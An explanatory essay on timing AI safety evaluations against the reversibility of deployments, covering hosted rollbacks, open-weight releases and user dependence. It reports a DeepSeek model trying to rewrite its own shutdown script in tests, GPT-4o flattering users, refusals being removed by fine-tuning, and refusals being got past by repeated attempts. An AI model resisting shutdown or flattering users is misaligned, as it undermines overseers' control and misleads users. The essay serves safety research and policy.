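# Timing AI safety evaluation before deployment becomes hard to reverse

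## What makes a deployment hard to reverse

Deployment is when a developer lets people or other software start using an AI model. Safety evaluation is any planned measurement of the harm a system does or can do. Developers, governments and outside researchers can evaluate a model before deployment, while it is reaching its first users, or long afterwards. The timing matters because some deployments are harder to reverse than others. If a model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can replace it within hours, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

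A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model because the model runs on the provider's computers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both of which were hosted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, and complying meant disabling both models for every customer. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) is time-stamped 10:36 that evening, so the withdrawal took at most a little over five hours. Anthropic described it as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

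A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A company that hosts its model can push a fix to all users at once, while a publisher of open weights can only issue a better version, which helps if people who built on the old one switch. The framework also covers models found after release to carry unacceptable risk. By then the developer can no longer suspend the release, and any response depends on what the surrounding ecosystem can do. The Chinese developer Z.AI, one of the two organizations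 behind the framework, publishes open weights itself, so these limits apply to its own releases.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns of risks that spread "internationally and irreversibly" once a model's weights are released. Its priorities include testing for worst-case misuse before release by deliberately retraining the model to do harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

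David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described the general problem before modern AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge worried that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known line, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

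Collingridge's own example was the car. Its design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have predicted leaded gasoline or urban air pollution. Decades later, everyone could see the damage, but change was hard. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that change becomes hard because other technologies grow up around a successful one and must change with it, an interdependence Collingridge called entrenchment.

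Writers on AI have readily taken up the idea. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects it to generative AI, where many risks have become apparent only after wide deployment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a similar trap for regulators, who postpone a decision until the evidence meets some agreed standard, by which time intervention may cost more or work less well. The paper advises acting on incomplete information, for example by amending safety standards when interim results from red-teaming (testing in which people play the attacker) point to a dangerous capability. Regulators will sometimes act on a false alarm, which does less harm if they can later undo the decision.

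Collingridge's remedy gets much less attention than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma often and rarely engage with the rest of the argument. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. The advice was to choose technologies whose errors are cheap to detect and cheap to correct, a property that Collingridge called corrigibility. (AI safety researchers use the same word for something else, an AI system that does not resist correction by its operators.)

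Collingridge favored options with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he favored options with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice then wastes less money. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialized infrastructure as warning signs. Leading AI models fit this list only partly, because their data centers are enormous and expensive but swapping one model for another on the same machines can be quick.

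Collingridge also wanted continuous "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error", which fairly describes the purpose of safety evaluation after release.

Croy objects mainly that correctability costs money and that, early on, nobody can tell how much of it to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of a system for monitoring it either. Later mistakes might also be too trivial or too rare to justify the expense. Croy therefore settles for a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct, and argues that most technologies allow at least some prediction.

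The objection is a good one, but for AI it applies to only some of the costs. A provider can measure how long a rollback takes by practicing one. *Real Option AI* (2025) proposes certifying systems as reversible and argues that the label is useful only if it is based on operational tests of how long a rollback takes, how well the provider can isolate whatever depends on the system, and whether auditors can check it. These tests measure how hard reversal is but not how bad the harm would be, so they don't settle Croy's question of how much to spend.

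The dilemma is also less crippling in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, often because a new technology carried familiar risks. A new engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Risk management went worse where the causal mechanism was new, where harm depended on how people and institutions responded to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. AI poses both familiar and unfamiliar risks. Help with writing malware is a variation on a known problem, while the effect of a chatbot on someone who talks to it every night is much less familiar. The article counts letting regulation lag and then catch up as a success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime.

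### Undoing a deployment and undoing its effects

A rollback returns a service to an earlier model or setting, but it may do nothing about harm that has already happened. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a hosted model for its advice line, and for nine days the model tells parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine. The provider finds the error and restores the old model in 20 minutes. By then, children have already taken the wrong dose, and some parents have written down the advice and may keep following it.

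Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, work out a precise version of this distinction for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, for instance by editing files or sending messages. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to put that state back, without another person's help.
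- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

These requirements apply well to whole deployments. A provider of a hosted model can usually meet the first two, since it can keep the old version and has the authority to switch back to it, but it fails the third as soon as a user acts on an answer. A publisher of open weights also fails the second, because it has no authority over other people's copies.

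Undoing a change can also cause damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer make a legitimate change, and then restored the saved original. This recovered the original exactly but erased the other writer's work. A procedure that merged the versions succeeded when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and did not merge them when they overlapped. These were small tests on synthetic files, but withdrawing a product that others have started building on can cause a similar problem.

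People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 agent tools, and one of the two authors reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 reviewed ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. These counts are weak evidence of which ratings were right, because the only reviewer was also an author. The reasons for the differences are more useful, and included whether to assume that outsiders had seen the change and who could perform the recovery.

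### Reversible at what cost, and by whom

Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is literally irreversible, because time does not run backwards, and then separates two more useful meanings. One concerns the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which economists call option value. The other concerns the loss of something distinctive or unique, which no later payment can replace.

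*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a scale of reversibility that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A decision's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether something else can substitute for what was lost. Under a simpler practical test for AI deployments, an effect is hard to reverse if undoing it is impossible or costs so much that those who could do it probably will not.

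Reversing a deployment can take time and agreement as well as money. A company that hosts a model can decide alone to withdraw it. Removing a model from a hospital's record system may need the hospital, the software supplier and perhaps a regulator to act together. Withdrawing an open-weight model completely would need everyone with a copy to delete it.

Whether a deployment is reversible also depends on who wants to reverse it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, and the government could compel it to, though the company disagreed with the order. Anthropic's customers could do neither. The shutdown was easy for Anthropic, but businesses that had built on the model lost it abruptly and could not switch it back on. A claim that a deployment is reversible is therefore incomplete unless it includes who would reverse it and who would bear the loss.

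Even hosted models can become hard to withdraw. Lock-in occurs when people keep using a technology because it has become hard to stop, and AI deployments can reach this state in three ways. People copy a model's weights, and the copies keep running even if the developer withdraws the model. Users come to depend on a system for work, advice or company, so withdrawing it hurts them. Companies and public bodies build products and procedures on a model, and they have to rebuild these if the model is removed.

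### The reversal window

The reversal window is the time after a deployment step during which people can still undo its effects at acceptable cost. For an evaluation to lead to a successful reversal, everything that follows the deployment step has to fit inside that window:

*time to detect the harm + time to decide + time to carry out the reversal ≤ reversal window*

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well on the standard test sets before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like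 it.

OpenAI's full rollout of the GPT‑4o update began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback finished about five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

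Reversing the update within five days was quick enough for the service itself, because the earlier version was still available. But someone who quit a job on the Friday because the chatbot approved may have lost the chance to undo that decision the same afternoon. The fault could have been found without mass use, since a test for sycophancy was feasible before release. OpenAI set about adding one afterwards.

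A single deployment can become hard to reverse in several ways, at different speeds. A model with open weights can be recalled only until roughly when the first outsider finishes downloading it, so any evaluation meant to inform the decision to release has to come before then. Tse and colleagues therefore want the test to cover what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by retraining them, and they set a lower threshold for a dangerous capability than they do for a hosted model. For harm that builds up over months of use, a test before release can look for warning signs but cannot measure the harm itself, which does not yet exist. An evaluation in the first week may find nothing for the same reason.

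A single evaluation date cannot suit every harm. An evaluation before release misses harms that arise only through use, while one six months later comes too late for anything that spread on the first day. The system may also change in between. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, training methods, model architecture, tools or method of release. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up across successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable alone.

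Harms are difficult to manage when they take longer to detect than to become permanent. An evaluator who waits for direct evidence of such a harm cannot expect to reverse it. The remaining options are to rely on earlier, weaker signs or to slow the deployment, for instance by releasing in stages, so that fewer people are affected while the evidence comes in.

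## Model weights that can be copied

A model's weights are ordinary computer files, and once they are published, people can download them like any other file. The most advanced version of WizardLM-2, a language model that Microsoft researchers published in April 2024, has 141 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 282 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in about 38 minutes. Publishers who change their minds after release have roughly that long to delete the files before someone else has a complete copy.

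### From upload to private copies

The publisher's control weakens in steps:

1. The publisher uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Until someone finishes downloading them, the publisher can still correct or delete the files, and doing so affects every public copy there is.
2. An outsider completes a download. The publisher can now offer that person a better version but cannot install it, and cannot see what the person asks the model, because the model runs without contacting its publisher. Deleting the original page leaves the copy intact.
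3. Downloaders upload mirrors, which are identical copies on other accounts and sites. Before this, deleting the original page at least kept new users away. Now the publisher has to ask each host to remove its copy, and the download counter on the original page no longer shows how far the model has spread.
4. People publish altered versions. Some compress the weights to run on cheaper machines, while others retrain the model for a new task or strip out its refusals. A host that searches for files identical to the original will miss these versions, and a fix for the original may not work on them.
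5. Companies and individuals keep private copies on their own servers, sometimes on machines with no internet connection. Nobody knows how many exist. A court could order people to delete them but would struggle to check that they had.

The publisher therefore loses the power to patch, monitor or withdraw a copy at the second step, when an outsider obtains it. The later steps, which can follow quickly, turn that one copy into many. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, four widely used software packages for running models supported it from the first day.

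Very large models are a partial exception. At one byte per parameter, Inkling needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users of such a model will rent access from hosting companies, which could agree to stop offering it. That would cut off casual users but do little to stop a well-funded attacker with private machines, and tests for dangerous capabilities are mostly about that kind of attacker.

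### WizardLM-2

Microsoft's researchers announced WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and deleted it a few hours later. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* cites reporting by The Information that the team had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test required before release. Several people had downloaded the model by then, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

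In July 2026, more than two years after the deletion, Hugging Face still offered one of these copies and showed 9,808 downloads of it in the previous month. The copy's page lists the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the files and describes that permission as irrevocable. Microsoft would therefore have had a weak legal case for removing the copies, even if it could have found them all.

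Microsoft withdrew the model because it had missed a toxicity test, not because of a bad result, so the case is little evidence of how harmful the model was. The problem was that Microsoft released the weights before running the test. If Microsoft had only hosted the model, it could have taken it offline while somebody ran the test. Once the weights were public, people could still learn from a toxicity test what they had downloaded, but Microsoft could no longer use the result to decide who got the model.

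### Why testing the released version is not enough

Even if Microsoft had run the toxicity test and the model had passed, the result would have applied only to the model as Microsoft shipped it. Anyone with the weights can change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it prepared its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which it had released in stages in 2019.

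In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of an open-weight model to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out. The company released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

OpenAI published its worst-case tests the same month. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) criticizes the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses unsafe requests, because those figures describe the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. The OpenAI team therefore modified gpt-oss as such an attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

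A short round of extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without weakening the model's general abilities. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the researchers' approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. A developer who looked only at the first score would have concluded that the model could not provide dangerous information on the subject.

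For the second part, the team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods and gave the model a web browser for biology and a terminal for cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

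OpenAI researchers then compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted service. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

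In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, usually by a small margin, but it fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

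The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

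Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available to the public, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. It is a more useful test than a refusal rate, but it has some important limits:

- The team did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it was.
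- The team may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.
- Most of the tests measure harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some have margins of error several points wide.

Another limit is that the test measured only what people could get out of the model with the methods of mid-2025, while the release is permanent. Attackers can keep applying newer training methods and better tools to the same weights for years. The cybersecurity result seems especially likely to become outdated, because software that helps a model plan and keep track of its work could make up for some of the failures the team saw. A developer who relies on a worst-case test before publishing a model's weights should leave a margin for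 such improvements, but nobody knows how large it should be.

### The release rules of Thinking Machines and DeepSeek

Two companies that publish open weights set out rules in 2026 for deciding when to release them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on July 31, soon after Inkling's release, bases the decision on both the model and the world it enters. The company asks which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It also asks whether organizations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built good defensive tools.

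Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. Thinking Machines proposes intermediate steps, such as monitored access to a hosted model, fine-tuning on the company's own machines, and early access for vetted defenders. At each step the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports. The weights stay with the company throughout, so it can reverse any of these steps.

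Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly tested whether releasing its weights would add to the risk from existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the model to look for worst-case capabilities, much as OpenAI had done. The outside testers covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its operators' work. The company also considered whether Inkling's ease of customization would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. It concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

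DeepSeek, a Chinese developer and one of the best-known publishers of open weights, released a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosting a model and publishing its weights require separate approvals. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes separate evaluations for the two. This separation makes sense because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

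DeepSeek grades each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each area gets its own grade, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be the strongest available at one dangerous thing. The grades compare the model with others:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can host them and publish their weights under its standard procedures.
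- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed ones. Before publishing, DeepSeek must compare the risk with its "red lines" (limits it will not cross), put safeguards in place, test the model without guardrails, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must approve here too.

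The tests without guardrails measure a risk that exists even if nobody retrains the model. A hosted service can filter a model's inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the provider's filters. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with filters on and 40% with them off. A decision to publish the weights should be based on the 40% figure.

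In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed Chinese account of the policy, 程 (2026) adds that DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. DeepSeek monitors published weights by following news and research about the model and accepting feedback through its contact channels. This is probably about all a publisher can do, but it falls far short of watching live traffic on a hosted service.

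When a model is graded by comparison with those already available, its risk level can fall even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose DeepSeek rates a model L2 for cyberattacks in January and holds back the weights. In March a competitor publishes a slightly stronger open model. DeepSeek's model now counts as L1 in that area, and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. This is partly reasonable, because attackers already have something better. But it means that one publisher's mistake loosens the standard for every later release, and withdrawing the first model doesn't restore it. Tse and colleagues warned that small risks can add up across releases in this way, and Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well for the same reason. DeepSeek's red lines provide a check for absolute risk in L2 and L3 models, but its policy does not require a red-line analysis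 for L1 models.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how strictly it applies the rules. The document's status is also uncertain. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), noted on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day after it went up, and gave no reason.

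The Chinese government seems to be moving in a similar direction. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach under which developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China.

### Why withholding weights may only postpone the spread

A developer that keeps its weights private controls its own model, but it cannot stop other developers from building and publishing a similar one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For open models released between January and September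 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and the simulated networks also lack the active defenders a real attacker might meet.

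The open models were also cheaper. A long run on one of these networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test, however. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts.

The estimate covers only hacking. For AI capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data and gives a gap of four to eight months. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed an unusually large jump in hacking ability. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match that jump.

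AISI's figures suggest that withholding a model gives defenders a few months, which is long enough to fix a lot of software. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Uren (2026), who argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have closed the gap and that limiting powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users is no longer possible. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Withholding mostly delays the problem unless defenders use the closed model to find and patch such flaws first, which would make an open model that arrives five months later less useful to attackers.

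The gap also depends partly on what developers choose to publish. A handful of them produce the strongest open models, and if they began withholding their best models, as DeepSeek's policy would sometimes require, the gap could grow again. One developer acting alone would achieve less, since a competitor might publish a similar model within weeks. This is one reason for governments to care about common rules for open weights, even if individual companies already have sensible ones.

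Theft is another way for weights to spread. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA language model only with approved researchers, but somebody posted them on a public forum within about a week. A thief who broke into a developer's servers might keep the weights secret, leaving the developer unaware that it had lost control. Withdrawing a hosted model therefore works only if nobody has stolen its weights. DeepSeek's policy includes protection against stolen weights and unauthorized release.

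A developer can imitate a model without access to its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This routine technique passes on some of the first model's skills but doesn't produce an exact copy. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of training its model Inkling.

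Imitation can also happen by accident. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has said that its base model may have unintentionally gained some knowledge from OpenAI's models through web pages containing their answers. A provider can ban customers who harvest answers in bulk, but it cannot retrieve answers people have already posted online. Keeping the weights private does little to prevent this kind of imitation unless the provider also limits who can use the model.

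### The case for openness and the option to release later

Open weights have large benefits, some of which exist because the publisher cannot take the model back. A business running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been safe from a shutdown like that of Fable 5. AISI counts this among the advantages of open weights, along with lower cost and data privacy. Giving publishers a way to recall open models would take away part of this independence.

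Open weights also let more people look for problems. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings, repeat a developer's tests and run new ones without asking permission. AISI does some safety research that requires access to weights. Open weights may well help people detect harms sooner, but they also remove the most direct way of stopping them. Researchers' findings can still help people build defenses and help other developers avoid the same fault.

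Security specialists can run an open model locally and adapt it to protect their own systems. DeepSeek argues that this makes society less dependent on any single provider. Thinking Machines is concerned that without strong open models, only a few laboratories could end up knowing how to train and deploy AI. Openness also pushes prices down, as AISI's cost figures suggest. How much these benefits offset the risk depends on the model. If it is no better at hacking than what attackers already have, the benefits could easily outweigh the risk. If it is far better, attackers might exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Thinking Machines admits that the overall effect is uncertain.

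However, a developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, whereas withholding them leaves the option to publish later. Thinking Machines adds that a model it holds back today may become less risky as defenses improve.

This favors waiting, though not indefinitely, when the risk is serious and the tests are incomplete. Researchers and businesses lose the use of the model in the meantime, and a model that comes out a year late may no longer interest many of them. Waiting also has to produce something, such as a finished worst-case test or a round of security patches. OpenAI's delay of about three weeks caused little of this loss, and a similar delay would have given Microsoft ample time to run one toxicity test.

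## Users who come to depend on a system

A provider can switch off a hosted model at any time, but people who have used it for a year may find it hard to manage without it. Four different processes can cause this, and some are much easier to undo than others:

- Habit builds through repetition, until people open a chatbot without really deciding to. It can fade if they stop for long enough or find another routine.
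- Skill loss happens when people stop practicing something because the AI does it for them. They can often relearn a skill they once had, but someone who started with the AI may never have learned it.
- Emotional attachment grows out of repeated conversations, especially personal ones. Time and other relationships may weaken it, but switching off the model can cause grief.
- Stored personal history includes past chats, saved memories and instructions that fit a system to one person. Moving it elsewhere requires a provider that allows export and another system that can use the files.

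Most studies measure how dependence begins, but few take the AI away and check whether people recover. That evidence is needed to judge whether the effects are reversible.

### Habit and switching between chatbots

In *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, 11 participants described growing closeness and habitual use. One said that after six months, they started conversations more or less automatically. A Reddit user described in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) wanted to quit long before they did but kept putting it off.

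These accounts show that some people form strong habits, but many others stop easily. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personas. About 12 months later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had quit. The heaviest users at the start were more likely to have stayed (odds ratio 1.95). Almost two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, so the true share of quitters could be quite different.

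*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to use a chatbot with people assigned to play word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had used the chatbot since, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing word games. Regular use during a study evidently doesn't always create a habit.

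Many people also use several chatbots. In a trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI, about 35% of the 981 participants had used assistants other than ChatGPT, such as Gemini or Claude, more than a few times a week (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

This is good evidence that the habit of opening one company's app doesn't lock users in. It has almost no bearing on skill loss, because someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude still isn't practicing the skill. It is also weak evidence about attachment and stored history, since the people who switch most easily are probably those with the least of either.

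Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to testing whether the effects of regular use can be undone. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, a small effect. Some participants had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People who had held their accounts longer improved more, which suggests the effect of chatbot use builds up over time but can still be partly reversed.

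The habit of using AI was harder to change. The two-week group reported using AI less afterwards, but among the 326 people who shared their usage records, usage did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

### Skills that people stop practicing

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centers introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which the doctors found at least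 one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Doctors might have missed more because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

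| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided procedures. That is plausible, but the Norwegian team did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether its doctors lost skill and then recovered it.

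The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some did very few procedures in the last phase. All 13 had performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the trial can't show what happens to doctors who train with AI from their first day.

Short experiments have found that people can do worse on their own after only minutes of using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people who had used AI on 12 fraction problems then solved 57% of three further problems without it, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. However, the researchers dropped participants who did badly in the practice phase, and AI help could have kept weaker participants in the AI group.

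The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may not be entirely due to it. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the results don't show whether the loss would have lasted until the next morning.

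*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence of harm when participants lost their AI assistant, and modest gains among less educated participants. But the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so the questions tested what they had retained more than whether they could do a new task alone.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, which could explain the gap. The more useful finding for evaluators is that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they did without it. A company that tracks only how well its staff perform with AI could therefore miss a loss of skill.

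### Attachment and stored history

Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. Average loneliness fell slightly. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, with regression coefficients of 0.03 and 0.10 after adjusting for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not randomize usage time, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more.

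In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomized how warm or distant a chatbot was by adjusting an open-weight model's internal activity. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions raised separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

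People grew more attached to the warmer versions even as their appeal wore off. The warmer versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4, but separation distress kept rising. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and the warmer versions produced roughly one extra case of this for every 23 people. Distress rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

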